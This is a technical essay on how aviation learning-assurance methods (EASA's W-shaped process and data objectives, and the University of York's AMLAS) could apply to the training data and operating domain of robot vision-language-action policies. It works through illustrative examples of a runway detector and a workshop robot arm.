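# Applying aviation learning assurance and training-data requirements to robot policies

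## What learning assurance is and how robot policies are trained

Learning assurance is a set of planned activities and records that a developer uses to show that a trained model works as intended, including on inputs absent from its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their systems, developed the idea for neural networks in aviation. Developers who use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gather similar evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Both methods place heavy emphasis on where the data came from, what it covers, and how closely it resembles the inputs the system will receive in service.

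A robot policy is the learned function that turns what a robot senses, and any instructions it receives, into actions. Many developers now start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of many robots from different laboratories. No law requires them to follow aviation's learning assurance process. Whether they could follow it and how useful the resulting evidence would be depend on how the process works and how robot policies are trained.

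### Why tracing code to requirements fails

Aviation gains confidence in ordinary software largely by tracing the links between requirements and code. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. They record the links in both directions, so an assessor can trace any line of code to its requirement, or a requirement to its code and tests. The developer must justify or remove any code that serves no requirement. The general name for this approach is development assurance.

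*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera system that detects other aircraft in flight. Requirements can be traced to the code in its conventional software, but not in the same way through its neural network. The conventional software may include a rule that suppresses detections when the aircraft carrying the camera is below a specified height. A few lines of code can compare the two heights, and tests on either side of the threshold can check that code. The neural network detects the aircraft. It takes an image tile of 512 by 512 pixels and outputs boxes around flying objects, each with a category and a confidence value. "Detect aircraft" is a reasonable requirement for the whole system, but the developers used a network because nobody can refine that requirement into rules about pixel values.

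The chain from requirements to code therefore breaks at its lowest level. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) argues that a network's code is not comparable to classical code, and that the requirements for tasks that need networks typically have no low-level form. The code is mostly matrix arithmetic and can be identical in a network that finds aircraft and one that finds cats. The two networks differ in their millions of numerical weights, none of which can be traced to a requirement. Coverage testing is also less informative. Engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every branch of a program, but a single image exercises nearly all the code of a typical network, whether or not the output is correct.

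*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about the missing low-level design, but also cites a lack of determinism. This second explanation is less convincing, because a network with frozen weights generally gives the same output for the same input, apart from small hardware effects and designs that deliberately sample random noise. Generalisation is the harder problem, because nobody can work out from the requirements what the network will output for an input that hasn't been tried.

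The development processes also do not match. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts the repeated cycles of machine-learning development with aviation standards, which proceed through documents and gated phases. More documentation at each gate would not supply the missing link between requirement and behaviour.

### EASA's answer: the W-shaped process

EASA worked on the problem with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up building autonomous flight software. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing system as its example. EASA called the resulting report a first major step in defining learning assurance. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used the traffic detector. It covered questions left open by the first, mainly how to transfer a trained model to the hardware that will run it.

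The current definition of learning assurance is in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning. It covers the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the learned component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalises sufficiently and is robust. Since an assessor cannot check the component by reading its weights, the evidence has to come from the data, the training and the tests.

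Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design running down the left side and verification climbing the right. The learning version has two dips, hence the W. As Cima and colleagues set out the steps, they run as follows for the traffic detector:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers state what the system must do and allocate part of that to the learned component. This remains ordinary systems engineering.
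2. **Data management.** The team collects, labels and processes images, and creates separate sets for training, validation and testing according to the requirements.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, the team fixes the metrics, the candidate network designs, the rule for choosing among them, and the software and hardware for training.
4. **Model training.** The team fits models on the training data and compares them on the validation data, going round this loop until one performs best.
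5. **Learning process verification.** The chosen model meets the test data for the first time. The team estimates how well it generalises and passes its failure cases to the safety assessment.
6. **Model implementation.** Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by storing the weights at lower precision or removing some of them.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check execution time and memory use, and whether the converted model is still as accurate as the one they tested.
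8. **Independent data and learning verification.** A final check establishes that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data meets its requirements.
9. **Requirements verification.** The process returns to ordinary systems engineering, and the team checks the component and then the whole system against the original requirements.

The fourth and fifth steps are easy to confuse, and Cima and colleagues concede that the 2020 report's wording on this point was somewhat misleading. Test data must stay out of the training loop. If a team tries several models on the test set and keeps the best, its score no longer reliably estimates performance on new data, unless the team controls those comparisons carefully.

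The W supplements conventional assurance. EASA draws a dotted line across the diagram, with traditional methods above it and learning-specific methods below, and the rest of the aircraft system goes through its usual V in parallel. EASA also limits how much can depend on the new evidence. Aviation grades items by how severe the effects of their failure could be, with level A the most critical. For supervised learning, where the data includes the right answers, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain no level A or B items, because it lacks operating experience and some of the means of compliance for the most critical levels do not yet exist. For unsupervised learning, it will at first accept only level D.

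### How a vision-language-action policy is made

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images, the robot's own state and a written instruction, and outputs motions. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such systems into a perception module, a "brain" that combines the inputs and plans, and an action module that produces motor commands. It reports that nearly all the leading VLA models build the brain on a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone.

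A developer, often not the robot maker, first trains the backbone on very large collections of images and text from the web, for instance by having it predict the words that accompany a picture. This stage involves no robot. The backbone learns general associations between words and what things look like, so the policy may respond correctly to "the stapler" even if no robot recording includes one.

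The backbone then needs a way to produce motion. One approach divides the range of each continuous command, such as a change in wrist angle, into a fixed number of bins and treats each bin as an extra word. RT-2, which Xu and colleagues call a milestone, extended a vision-language model's output this way. Other policies, such as π0, add a separate component that turns random noise into a smooth movement step by step. Many policies output a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, all at once.

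Developers next train the policy on pooled demonstrations. A demonstration, or episode, is one recorded performance of a task, usually by a person steering the robot. The recording contains the camera images, joint positions, gripper state and the person's command at each moment, and the whole episode is labeled with an instruction such as "put the cup on the tray". The robots in a pool differ in embodiment, meaning their arms, grippers, cameras and control interfaces. Commands from one laboratory may specify joint angles, while those from another specify the gripper's position. Before training, developers must convert these records to compatible formats, rescale the numbers and decide how often to draw examples from each collection. All three choices affect the policy, and an assessor would want to see them.

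Learning to reproduce demonstrated behaviour is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each recorded moment becomes a question with a known answer. Write *o* for the observation (images and robot state), *l* for the instruction, *a* for the demonstrator's action and π(*a* | *o*, *l*) for the probability that the policy assigns to that action. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

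−log π(*a* | *o*, *l*)

over all recorded moments. The quantity is small when the policy gives high probability to what the person did. Where actions are bins, this is the same calculation that trains a language model to predict the next word. Policies that generate motion from noise use a different formula for the same purpose. In either case the developer has input–answer pairs, so imitation learning counts formally as supervised learning, the kind for which EASA's guidance is most developed.

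The developer then fine-tunes the policy by continuing its training on a smaller set of demonstrations from the target robot, meaning the specific robot, with its software and workplace, for which someone is assembling evidence. Fine-tuning adapts the policy to that robot's cameras, gripper and tasks, but can weaken abilities it had before. Some developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates its own training data by attempting tasks. Each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

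The W-shaped process has one data-management step and one training loop, but a VLA policy is trained in three or four rounds, often at different organisations. The organisation that must produce the evidence, called the applicant in aviation, may control only the last round. Fine-tuning fits the W reasonably well, but the earlier rounds don't, even though they shape the same weights.

### Why a policy's errors compound

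Even with control over the earlier data, a difficulty would remain because a policy's output moves the arm, and the arm's new position determines the next image. The traffic detector avoids this difficulty, at least while its output is advisory and a pilot does the flying, because missing a helicopter doesn't change the next camera frame. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a cup's handle and tips the cup. If the demonstrators never did this, the policy now receives images unlike any in its training data. Its next action is less reliable and can take the robot further from familiar situations.

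A short calculation shows how bad this can get. Let a task last *T* steps, and let ε be the chance, at each step, that the policy acts wrongly in a situation the demonstrators themselves reached. If the inputs arrived regardless of the policy's actions, the expected number of wrong actions would be ε*T*. When the policy chooses its own inputs, a first mistake at step *t* can spoil that step and every later one, *T* − *t* + 1 in all. The chance that the first mistake falls at any particular step is at most ε. Adding up over all the steps gives an upper limit of

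ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

The limit grows with the square of the task's length. A robot that acts ten times a second for fifty seconds takes 500 steps. If ε is 0.001, the first formula gives 0.5 wrong actions per task, and the second gives about 125.

This is a worst case because it assumes that the policy never recovers. Real policies often recover, particularly if the demonstrations include recoveries or if people have corrected the policy in situations it reached on its own. Predicting actions in chunks also reduces the number of decisions, though the robot then reacts later to unexpected events. How much these methods help depends on the task and can't be determined from the demonstrations alone.

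The error rate on held-out demonstrations estimates ε, which measures the policy's errors in situations that people brought about. Two policies with the same ε can succeed at very different rates once they control the robot. A good recorded test set can provide much of the evidence needed for a detector in the fifth step of the W, but a policy also needs trials in which it acts. Representativeness, the requirement that data have the same distribution as the inputs in operation, is also harder to state for a policy, because part of that distribution does not exist until the policy does, and retraining changes it.

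### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The aviation framework is unfinished. In the foreword to Issue 02 of the concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA describes the contents as usable objectives but not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Issue 02 covers assistance to people (Level 1) and human–AI teaming (Level 2), where the user keeps full oversight and can override the system. A robot working with nobody watching would correspond to advanced automation (Level 3). Issue 02 leaves that level for later, along with reinforcement learning and generative AI built on large language models. Much of what distinguishes a VLA policy therefore falls outside Issue 02, the version that has had the most use.

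Formal rules are following slowly. EASA's terms of reference make Issue 02 the basis for the rulemaking. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presented as a set of detailed specifications responding to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that a second proposal would come in 2026. Comments on the first closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet published its responses. The second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

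Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, according to the announcement (EASA, 2026), which set 12 August as the deadline for comments. An EASA paper for a conference of civil aviation directors dates the issue to 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is developing the industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on running neural networks on avionics hardware, notes that the standard promotes a W-shaped lifecycle and will probably be recognised by regulators as a means of compliance. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning has a target of June 2027.

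None of this binds robot makers, who would be borrowing the method from aviation. EU product law could make comparable evidence compulsory. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, governs the safety of the machine as a whole. Current standards for industrial robots, chiefly the two parts of ISO 10218 revised in 2025, cover topics such as stopping functions, speed limits and guarding. They do not set training-data requirements like those in Article 10, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

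An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 changed how Article 10, the AI Act's data article, applies to machines. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, it moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of the AI Act's annex where sectoral law takes the lead. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 10 is not among the few provisions that still apply directly to such products. Instead, the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements, including those on data, into the Machinery Regulation through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, a maker who meets the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to conform. The amendment also narrowed the class of systems affected. Under recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety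 function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and automation or convenience alone does not qualify. A learned detector that stops the arm when a person approaches would qualify, but a policy that only puts cups on trays probably would not. However, the new duties also cover AI systems that are themselves machinery products, and how far that wording extends to a robot policy is unsettled.

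## What EASA and AMLAS ask for about data

EASA sets out what it wants from data as numbered objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a suggested way of meeting the objective that EASA may still refine. AMLAS addresses similar topics in a stage of work that ends with a written argument. Both are easiest to follow when applied to a narrow perception task, such as visual landing or detecting runway incursions. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists these among the uses of machine learning in aviation.

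Suppose a company mounts a camera in the nose of a light aircraft. During daytime approaches, a neural network finds the four corners of the runway in each image. A display then outlines the runway for the pilot, who still flies the aircraft. This detector and its figures are invented to illustrate real data requirements.

### Operating conditions and data requirements

Under objective DA-03, the applicant must define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work, and trace them, where possible, to the conditions set for the whole system. The two sets of conditions can differ. For example, the aircraft may be allowed to land in visibility of 1.5 km, while the company limits the detector to visibility of at least 3 km because it performs poorly in haze. EASA permits narrower ranges for this reason and, in exceptional cases,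 wider ones where they improve the model. The component's ODD may also need extra parameters, such as camera blur from vibration. Some ranges depend on other parameters. A pilot can easily correct a certain sideways offset 3 km out, but the same offset may be unflyable at 300 m.

A table of parameters, ranges, dependencies and trace links would satisfy DA-03. The main check on it is a review under DA-07 by experts in the aircraft system and in machine learning, because no test can show that the table is complete. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from recorded data instead, because the ranges of single parameters can be evident but the connections between them are sometimes almost impossible to define beforehand, for instance where they depend on the weather. The method places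 a mathematical function around each recorded condition and counts a new condition as inside the ODD if it lies close enough to the recorded ones. This could expose omissions in an expert's table. However, if the applicant used the same recordings to define the ODD and to show that the data cover it, they would be weak evidence of completeness, because an ODD drawn around the recordings is covered by them almost by construction.

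Under DA-04, the applicant writes data quality requirements (DQRs) covering relevance, origin, annotation, format, accuracy, resolution, traceability, protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the data sets. The suggested means of compliance starts from ED-76A, an existing aviation data standard, and includes timeliness, meaning confidence that the data will still apply during the period of use. Airports repaint and extend runways, so the label on an old photograph may no longer be correct.

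For the runway detector, one DQR might require each labelled corner to lie within two pixels of the true corner. Another might forbid images of the same airport from appearing in both the training and test data. EASA provides the headings and leaves the applicant to set and justify the numbers. If data comes from outside the company, the applicant may treat a later point in the processing chain as its origin, but must then explain how the data was managed before that point.

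### From collection to three data sets

Objectives DM-01 to DM-06 follow the data from its sources to the three sets that the W-shaped process uses. EASA names no fixed document for each, but the evidence for the runway detector could look like this:

- DM-01, collection. The applicant identifies the data sources and collects data in line with the ODD and the DQRs. A source register and a sampling plan would show which airports, seasons and light conditions the company chose, and why. It may fill gaps with altered copies of real images or with synthetic ones.
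- DM-02, labelling. For supervised learning, every label must satisfy the DQRs. The evidence is a set of written annotation rules, with the results of an audit in which a second team relabels a sample. A company that outsources the work must set the supplier's quality requirements.
- DM-03 and DM-04, preparation. The applicant defines and documents each operation on the data, such as harmonising units, filling in missing values or removing outliers. The DQRs must still hold afterwards. Cropping an image, for example, shifts the pixel coordinates of the runway corners, so the labels must shift too.
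- DM-05, feature engineering. Where engineers turn raw data into hand-designed inputs, they document the transformation. A network that learns directly from images usually has no such step, and a short statement to that effect would do.
- DM-06, allocation. The applicant divides the data into training, validation and test sets that meet the independence requirement. An allocation record lists what went where and the rule for dividing it.

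Automated checks can miss an altered image that violates a data requirement. Mirroring runway photographs easily doubles a data set, but it also reverses the painted runway numbers, which never appear that way on a real runway. The effect depends on which features the network uses to find the runway corners, so the company has to record its decision to mirror the images and test how it affects the network.

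### Checking the data against its requirements

DM-07 requires verification throughout this work. EASA suggests means of compliance for five groups of properties: completeness, representativeness, accuracy and correctness, traceability, and independence.

To check completeness, the applicant can divide the range of each ODD parameter into intervals, forming a grid of boxes, and count the examples in each box. The applicant can also use principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two or three directions in which it varies most. A reviewer then looks for clusters and empty areas in the plot. EASA expects complete data to fill the plot evenly, but real flights often cluster, so data that matched them would too.

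Representativeness needs a comparison with operation. For a single measured quantity, such as the sun's elevation, the applicant could use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*data(*x*) be the proportion of images with a sun elevation of at most *x*, and *F*op(*x*) the same proportion for real landings. The test uses the largest gap between the two curves,

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*data(*x*) − *F*op(*x*)|.

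A large gap is evidence that the images do not follow the operational distribution. The company must obtain *F*op, perhaps from flight records, and the reliability of the result depends on the quality of those records. EASA warns that tests on such simple parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. One alternative, from EASA's first project with Daedalean, is a function that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. The applicant must show that the function gives high values for suitable data and low values for unsuitable data. Neither kind of test needs labels, but somebody still has to choose convincing examples of unsuitable data. EASA advises setting the criteria for choosing a technique in advance, to avoid justifying a choice after seeing its results.

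Completeness and representativeness can pull against each other. If low sun straight ahead occurs on one landing in 200, a representative test set of 10,000 images contains about 50 of them, perhaps too few to judge the detector in glare. The company can deliberately collect more and then correct for it when calculating the overall error:

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is the error rate in condition *i* and *w*ᵢ is how often that condition occurs in operation. The test set as a whole is then no longer representative, but the weighted result can be. EASA asks for both properties in each of the three data sets and leaves the applicant to reconcile them.

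For accuracy, the applicant looks for errors from sensors, labellers, data cleaning and sampling. These include bias from relying on a single source or from using a different camera in development than in operation. For traceability, the applicant must be able to trace each data set unambiguously back through the intermediate files to its source, and to reproduce every operation. An assessor could ask the applicant to rerun the processing and compare the files.

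For safety-related uses, independence means that the test set shares no data points with the training or validation set. Two consecutive video frames could be split between the sets and still pass that check, even though they show nearly the same scene. This is why the company's DQR keeps all data from a given airport in the same set. EASA would ideally like test data to be collected in the real world and supplemented with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the limits of flight.

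### Coverage and control of versions

In DM-08, the last step of the data work, the applicant checks again that it identified the input space correctly, that the ODD still makes sense and that all three data sets meet their requirements. The test data must also cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA does not say what level is necessary.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note that how to demonstrate that level remains undetermined. An earlier project by EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace checked a small grid of mission patterns and operating environments, and judged the distribution by eye. Stefani and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, in which engineers merge related parameters, remove combinations that are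 impossible or not safety-critical, divide what remains into bins and require at least one executed scenario in every bin. Any empty bins show which further tests are needed. The procedure cut the space to be covered by roughly 60% on an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five variables, but a runway image can vary in many more ways than five variables can describe.

LM-16 adds a check on model testing. The applicant must evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". The natural reading is that every interval of one parameter should appear in the tests with every interval of each other parameter. Suppose the company divides distance and sideways offset into five intervals each, sun elevation into four, and approach angle, visibility and runway surface into three each. The full grid contains

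5 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,700

combinations, but only 218 distinct pairs of intervals. Each image fills 15 of those pairs at once, so a modest test set can cover them all.

Pairwise coverage requires fewer tests, but it can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. A test set could include low sun with a wet runway, low sun at long range, and a wet runway at long range, but never all three together. If glare hides the runway only when all three occur, that test set will miss the problem despite complete pairwise coverage. LM-16 partly compensates by requiring checks of the model's stability, meaning its resistance to small input changes such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD.

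CM-01 requires configuration management for the collected data, the three data sets and the tools that transformed them. Each needs an identity, a version, controlled changes and an archive. The evidence is a record that lets someone retrieve, years later, the exact data used to develop a particular model. Among the objectives that connect the data to the rest of the process, RU-01 to RU-03 cover models trained elsewhere, and LM-04 and LM-14 cover mathematical limits on how far performance can fall on new data.

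EASA's newer proposals seem to keep most of this. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explained that NPA 2025-07 would require organisations to define the operational domain and show that all three data sets accurately represent it. The proposal includes traceability, independence, quality controls, labelling where necessary and continuing verification, and emphasises bias and fairness, particularly where personal data is involved. It would also bar learning during operation, which Issue 02 already excludes. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions no change to the data objectives.

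### The data stage of AMLAS

Data management is the third of AMLAS's six stages. By this point the developer has worked out what the learned component must do for the system to be safe. For the runway detector, one safety requirement might be that the displayed outline lies within a stated distance of the true runway in at least 99% of images. The developer now has to decide what data a model needs to learn this and a tester needs to check it.

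The first activity is to write four kinds of data requirements. Relevance is how closely the data must match the intended setting, which would rule out satellite photographs of runways. Completeness is how well the data cover measurable dimensions of that setting, such as visibility and distance. Accuracy is how faithfully the recordings and labels reflect reality, and balance is how the examples are spread across classes and conditions. A separate justification report explains why these requirements are enough to support the safety requirements.

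The developer then collects the data, preprocesses it and, where useful, augments it. This produces three sets: development data for building the model, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data for judging the finished model. EASA's nearest equivalents are training, validation and test data. The developer keeps a generation log that explains how they produced each set and why they made the choices they did. In the third activity, the developer validates the sets against the requirements and records the results. A shortfall does not automatically end the process, but the developer must identify it and justify accepting it.

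The last activity joins these documents in an argument, for which AMLAS supplies a reusable pattern. In words, its structure is roughly this:

- Top claim: the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient.
  - Supporting claim: the data requirements are adequate for the component's safety requirements. The justification report is the evidence.
  - Supporting claim: the development, internal test and verification data meet those requirements.
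    - The developer argues separately for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The validation results are the evidence, and the generation log shows how the data came about.

The claim about the requirements is needed because checking data against the requirements can't reveal that one is missing. If nobody thought to require images of wet runways, a data set without any could pass every validation check. The assessor can use the justification report to ask why the developer considered the list of requirements adequate, much as the expert review under DA-07 allows in EASA's process.

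### The two schemes side by side

EASA starts from the operating conditions and works through a fixed set of objectives, while AMLAS starts from the component's safety requirements. AMLAS also gives the developer more freedom to choose the evidence, provided the argument is coherent. An applicant could use the same data sets and test results for both.

| Subject | EASA, Issue 02 | AMLAS, stage 3 | Where expert judgement replaces measurement |
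|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | ODD parameters, ranges and dependencies | Safety requirements for the learned component | Whether the list omits anything important |
| Match with real use | Representativeness: data follows the distribution in operation | Relevance and balance | Which features to compare, especially in images |
| Coverage | Test data covers the whole ODD; performance tests cover all pairs of parameters | Completeness along measurable dimensions | Width of the intervals and number of examples in each |
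| Correctness | Sensor, sampling and label errors stay within the DQRs | Accuracy of recordings and labels | The right label in ambiguous cases |
| Separation | Test set shares no data point with the others in safety-related uses | Verification data stays separate from development data | Which hidden links between sets matter |
| Records | Traceability to source; versions of data and tools | Generation log and validation results | Whether the recorded reasons are good ones |
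| Criticality | DQRs can become stricter at higher assurance levels; independence can relax at low ones | No fixed levels; the safety requirements determine how much the evidence must show | How much evidence is enough |
| End product | Evidence for each objective, with a closing check | A data argument within the safety case | Whether the remaining gaps are acceptable |

The row on criticality is less definite than aviation engineers may be used to. In EASA's one concrete example, the applicant for a low-criticality application might agree an acceptable proportion of data shared between the test set and the other sets, while a highly critical application would have to keep strict independence. EASA's 2026 paper for civil aviation directors also ties the effort to both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. Neither document converts a criticality level into a number of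 images or a maximum labelling error.

### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to find methods that applicants could use to meet these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) summarises the results.

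The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and drew on more than 80 references to compile a grid of candidate methods. They tried the methods first on small, simple data sets, then on larger ones that they knew well, and finally on aviation cases. The three cases were very different:

- A speech recogniser transcribed air traffic controllers' instructions. The target was a word error rate of 10% despite noise, fast speech and accents that included French and Chinese.
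- A vision system looked for lightning strikes and dents on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- A network reproduced the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its inputs are a few numbers, so its data is much easier to lay out on a grid.

The methods gave usable information on images and tables of numbers, and the project dismissed few of the methods. They gave no helpful results on numerical representations of speech. Galibert and colleagues found that most tools did not measure completeness or representativeness directly, and that none could isolate even some of the factors that affect these properties. Experts had to analyze all the results rigorously, and no method was sufficient alone.

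Existing tools can help a team find gaps and imbalances in its data during development. But they don't produce a score that an assessor can compare with a threshold, so two competent experts could look at the same plots and disagree about whether the data is complete. The project also tried to correct the imbalance in the ACAS Xu data, but this didn't clearly improve generalisation. It obtained precise values for LM-04's mathematical limits on moderately sized networks, but the values for deep networks were inconclusive.

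Galibert and colleagues recommend using both the ODD and the trained model to judge the data. The team uses the ODD to decide what to collect before training, then uses the model's errors to find where the data set needs adjustment. In practice this makes data work iterative, and the team has to consider on each pass whether the test set is still valid. According to EASA's guidance, returning to the data after testing may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

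### A runway detector that could pass

The runway company might succeed by checking its data and fixing the problems it finds. In its first count, it finds that 11 of the 218 pairs have no test images, and that each of the 11 involves either low sun or a wet surface. It fills these gaps by flying more approaches after rain and in the early morning and evening. A second team then compares a sample of labels with surveyed runway positions. It finds 1.2% of the corners more than two pixels out, traces most of these errors to one ambiguous instruction about worn paint, and has the affected images relabelled. A comparison with flight records shows too many summer images, so the company collects more in winter and weights its results by season.

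The company must still decide how many test images are enough. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the detector finds the runway at least 99% of the time. If the detector makes no mistakes in *n* independent images, the company needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* = 299. To support the same claim for each pair of conditions, taken one at a time, it needs 299 images in every pair. Distance and sideways offset alone form 25 pairs, and one image can fall into only one of them. The total is therefore at least 25 × 299 = 7,475 images, each from a separate approach because frames from the same approach resemble one another. Covering all 2,700 full combinations at the same standard would take 807,300. The first figure is expensive but conceivable for a company with several aircraft, or with access to other operators' recordings. The second probably is not.

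Success is possible in this task because the company can measure the main conditions and surveyors can establish where the runway is, so the right answer is not in dispute. The detector's output also does not steer the aircraft directly, and the pilot can look out of the window. The evidence can then support the narrow claim that, in the listed conditions, this version of the network with this camera finds the runway at the stated rate. It would not support a claim about grass strips or night landings.

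### Whether good data makes a system safe

Good data does not guarantee safe behaviour. The network could be trained on complete, representative and accurately labelled data and still learn to rely on the painted threshold markings, which appear in nearly every image. It would then do well on the test set and fail at an airport where snow covers the paint. An average can also hide dangerous failures. Galibert and colleagues point out that 95% accuracy means little without knowing how the 5% of errors are distributed. Five misses in a row on the same foggy approach could mislead a pilot, whereas five scattered over a hundred approaches are a nuisance.

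The objection is correct, and work on coverage supports it. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient. They draw on an older result about software testing, which is that a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Placing a test in every box of the ODD satisfies only the first condition.

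Both schemes ask for more than data evidence to show that a system is safe. EASA separately requires tests of performance, stability and robustness, including tests with adverse conditions and inputs outside the ODD, and uses the results in the safety assessment. The applicant must also plan to monitor the ODD and record data in service. In AMLAS, the data argument supports a larger safety case, with later stages for training the model, verifying it and deploying it in the complete system. Data evidence removes one important reason to doubt a test result, that the tests were wrong or unrepresentative, but other doubts require other evidence.

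That reply answers the charge that the schemes confuse good data with safety. It gives less assurance that the other evidence is independent, because many of the later tests use the same test set. For example, on some runways the landing threshold lies well beyond the start of the pavement. If the labelling team marked the start of the pavement in every image, the training and test data would share the mistake, and the detector would score well despite placing the start of the runway too early. Flight trials that compared the display with surveyed threshold positions would expose the error, because those positions do not come from the labelling team.

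## Writing the operating domain and data requirements for one robot

The runway company could measure its main conditions and check its answers against surveys. Both are harder to do for a robot that handles objects near people, so its ODD and DQRs are harder to write.

Suppose a company wants a one-armed mobile robot to carry trays of metal parts between storage racks and a bench in a workshop shared with people. Conventional software drives the robot from place to place, and a VLA policy controls the arm while it picks up or puts down a tray. An outside developer pretrained the policy on pooled data from many robots. The company then fine-tuned it on 3,000 demonstrations, which six operators recorded in four rooms by steering the arm remotely, and tested it in 600 trials across six other rooms. The example and all its figures are fictional, including the limits and thresholds below.

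### Ten parameters and their hazards

The company first has to state the scope of its claim. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026), a paper on formal guarantees for manipulation, limits each guarantee to stated types of task, environments and robots, and to intervals of physical parameters. If a real value lies outside its interval, the method gives no verdict. The company could limit its claim to this arm, with this gripper, camera set and software version, moving one tray at a time between a rack and a bench indoors.

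Before recording any demonstrations, the company measured conditions in the workshop and listed the ways people could get hurt. A tray or part could fall on someone, or the arm could strike someone, trap someone, or knock a loose object off a rack. Each parameter in the table affects at least one of these hazards. A dagger marks an edge level, where the task is close to the limit of the ODD.

| Parameter | Five levels inside the ODD | Outside the ODD | Main hazard | Read from |
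|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting at the tray (lux) | 150–300†, 300–500, 500–750, 750–1,000, 1,000–1,500† | Darker or brighter | Falling tray | Light sensor on the arm |
| Tray type | Shallow steel, deep steel, solid plastic, wire mesh, clear plastic† | Any other tray | Falling tray | Tray barcode |
| Loaded weight (kg) | 0.5–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5† | Over 5 | Falling tray | Force sensor in the wrist |
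| Off-centre load (cm) | 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5† | Over 5 | Falling parts | Force sensor in the wrist |
| Clutter (loose objects within 30 cm) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4† | 5 or more | Falling object | Count in the first image |
| Shelf height (m) | 0.4–0.6†, 0.6–0.8, 0.8–1.0, 1.0–1.2, 1.2–1.4† | Lower or higher | Falling tray | Shelf label |
| Tray angle on the shelf (degrees) | 0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20, 20–25† | Over 25 | Falling tray | Marker on the tray |
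| Camera offset from calibrated position (mm) | 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5† | Over 5 | Falling tray | Calibration target, each shift |
| Parking error (cm) | 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5† | Over 5 | Falling object | Marker on the rack |
| People present (nearest person, m) | None within 3, 2.5–3, 2–2.5, 1.5–2, 1–1.5† | Closer than 1 | Struck or trapped person | Laser scanner on the base |

For example, if a knock shifts the wrist camera by a few millimetres, the policy's estimate of the tray's position will be wrong. The gripper then closes on less of the rim, and a heavy tray can slip out as the arm lifts it. EASA asks only for a trace from each parameter to the operating conditions of the whole system. Linking each parameter to a hazard is closer to AMLAS, and it makes it easier to check the list for parameters that may not belong and hazards that no parameter covers.

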